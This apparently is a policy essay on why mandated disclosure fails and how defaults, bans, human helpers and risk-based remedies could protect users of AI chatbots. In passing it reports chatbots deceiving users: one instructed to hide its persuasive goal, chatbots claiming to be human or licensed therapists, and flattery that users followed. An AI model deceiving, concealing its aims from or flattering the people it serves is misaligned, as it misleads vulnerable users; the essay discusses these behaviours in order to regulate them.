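*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) reviewed research on US laws that require lenders, doctors, sellers and others to give people information. It concluded that these laws regularly fail because they work only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read, understand and use it. Simplifying the wording often doesn't help, because explaining a complex subject in simple words makes the text longer.

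Even a well-written notice competes with all the others people receive. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) discusses the US mortgage forms that did well in the consumer bureau's tests. Borrowers signing for a real loan receive at least 50 forms, including the tested one.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also consider disclosure unfair, because educated people benefit most from it. A German experiment by König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, supports this for AI labels. Participants read a short nutrition text, which for 383 of them ended with a note that ChatGPT had written it. Only 135 of them (35%) could name AI as the source afterward, and each extra year of education raised the odds of doing so by 14%. Years of education are only a rough guide to literacy, but this is some of the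 most direct evidence that AI labels inform people unequally.

Asked what should replace disclosure, Ben-Shahar and Schneider answer that "nothing necessarily needs to replace something that doesn't work." This is too sweeping for interaction notices. They accept that very simple information can help, such as the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County restaurants display in their windows, and "This is a computer program, not a person" is about as simple as a hygiene grade. Their criticism applies much better to data-use notices, which are more like mortgage forms.

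One alternative is to protect people through default settings, which apply if they do nothing. Suppose a company trains AI on its chatbot users' chats unless they opt out. 600 users don't want this, and 120 of them have low literacy. If half of the 480 confident readers find the opt-out switch, the company will still use the chats of the other 240. If only one in ten of those with low literacy finds it, the company will use the chats of 108 out of 120. Switching training off by default would protect all 600, even if none of them read the notice.

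Default settings disadvantage people who would benefit from a different setting but never find the switch. For example, someone with a poor memory might want a chatbot to remember earlier conversations, which is harder if memory is off by default. Companies can also undermine a default with a prominent "Turn on" button, as the cookie banner experiments suggest.

Banning some uses of data outright would prevent this but would take the choice away from everyone. Recordings for sign language technology are scarce, so some Deaf signers may want to contribute theirs. They could still do so if these uses were off by default and a clear request in sign language let them opt in.

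Lawmakers can also regulate what chatbots do. Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing, humanlike conversation (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Nine of the laws take effect in 2027. Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since July 1, 2026 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

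New York now goes further for children, with a law that bans companion chatbots from pretending to be human with users under 18. The governor signed it on October 28, 2026, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general can sue companies that break the law from January 1, and that the penalties could include shutting the chatbot down. Because the law covers only minors, it wouldn't have protected Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76.

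A rule against chatbots claiming to be human can be short. A Washington State Senate bill would have required operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from claiming to be human, "including when asked". The law Washington passed takes effect on January 1, 2027, and protects both adults and children. But according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026), it doesn't cover systems used only for customer service, such as a pension fund's chatbot.

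Banning chatbots from claiming to be human would help all four groups because they wouldn't have to read anything. Companies would have to check that the chatbot obeys the rule in every language it speaks. The ban would also need an exception for role play, since an immigrant might practice for a job interview with a chatbot that plays the employer. The chatbot could drop the role when the user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person.

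A ban on false claims wouldn't protect people from flattery, because participants in the flattery experiment followed the chatbot's lead even after reading that it was AI. New York's new law also prohibits flattery of minors. Popular AI (2026) notes in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that the line between encouragement and flattery is unclear, and that adults may have to prove their age to keep the restricted features. Age checks could be a barrier for older people who aren't used to them, or for immigrants whose documents the system doesn't recognize.

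### People and tools that can help

Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that people facing an important choice usually look for advice, not data. Someone who can't understand a notice may do better with a relative, an interpreter or a helpline than with a rewritten notice.

Relatives already do much of this work, as the factory workers in Lahore showed. A daughter who sets up a chatbot on her father's tablet can explain what it is and turn off training on his chats. But if she can also open his chat history, she can see what he asked about his health, his money or her. The UN Convention calls for safeguards so that people who help a disabled person make decisions respect that person's wishes and have no conflict of interest. A company could apply this by letting users choose a helper who can change settings but can't see chats.

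Helpers also don't always pass on what a notice says. König and colleagues asked participants to write a WhatsApp message telling a friend about the nutrition text. Of the 569 who wrote one, 17 mentioned AI. About half of the participants had never seen the note about ChatGPT, but even among those who had, at most 17 passed it on. An older person who gets health advice through a relative's messages may therefore never learn that a chatbot wrote it.

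Interpreters can answer questions and notice confusion, which a translated notice can't do. Professional interpreters are also better than relatives for private matters, such as a medical diagnosis. But nobody can provide an interpreter for every video label, so companies and public bodies should use interpreters for important decisions.

Many deaf people can't use a helpline that only takes phone calls. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A text line helps deaf people who write English comfortably, but Deaf signers who don't may need a video call with someone who signs.

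An AI assistant could explain its own notice at any hour, in many languages and without embarrassing the user. But its answers depend on its instructions. The chatbot in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr was instructed to hide its persuasive goal, so a user who asked about its purpose might have got a misleading answer. Even an assistant that isn't instructed to mislead can make mistakes, and the people who most need its explanation are the least able to check it against the written policy. For common questions, such as "Who can read this?", the company could have the assistant give fixed answers that a person has checked in each language.

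### Choosing a remedy by risk

A notice is the right tool when the fact is simple and people can act on it themselves. A default or a ban is better when most people would want the same protection, or when a mistake is hard to undo. Human help is needed when the right choice depends on someone's circumstances and the consequences are serious. The table applies these criteria to common situations.

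| What people need to know or decide | Main protection | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| They are talking to a computer program | Short notice that stays visible | Ban on claiming to be human |
| The chatbot can invent facts | Notice next to the answer | Link to an official source, and staff for questions about medicine or legal rights |
| The company wants to train AI on their chats | Training off by default | Clear request with two buttons |
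| A chat is about to become public | Private by default | Warning that names who will see it |
| The chatbot is trying to change their mind | Notice of its goal and who is paying for it | Ban on hiding the goal |
| The chatbot tells them they are always right | Limits on flattery | Notice as a backup |
| They are suicidal, or could lose their home | A trained person | Notice of how to reach that person |

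Suppose a city's housing office has a chatbot that handles 10,000 conversations a month. If staff spent 20 minutes on each one, they would need about 3,300 hours a month, or roughly 20 full-time employees. If 2% of the conversations involve an eviction or a legal deadline, handing only those to staff would take about 67 hours a month, less than half of one full-time job. The chatbot could answer the rest, with a plain notice and without people's chats being used to train AI.

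The office would still have to find the right 2%. Software that looks for the word "eviction" could miss a tenant with low literacy who writes "they put me out friday", or someone who describes the problem in Tigrinya. An always-available button for reaching a person by text, phone or sign language video would help some of the tenants the software misses, if they can tell what it is for.
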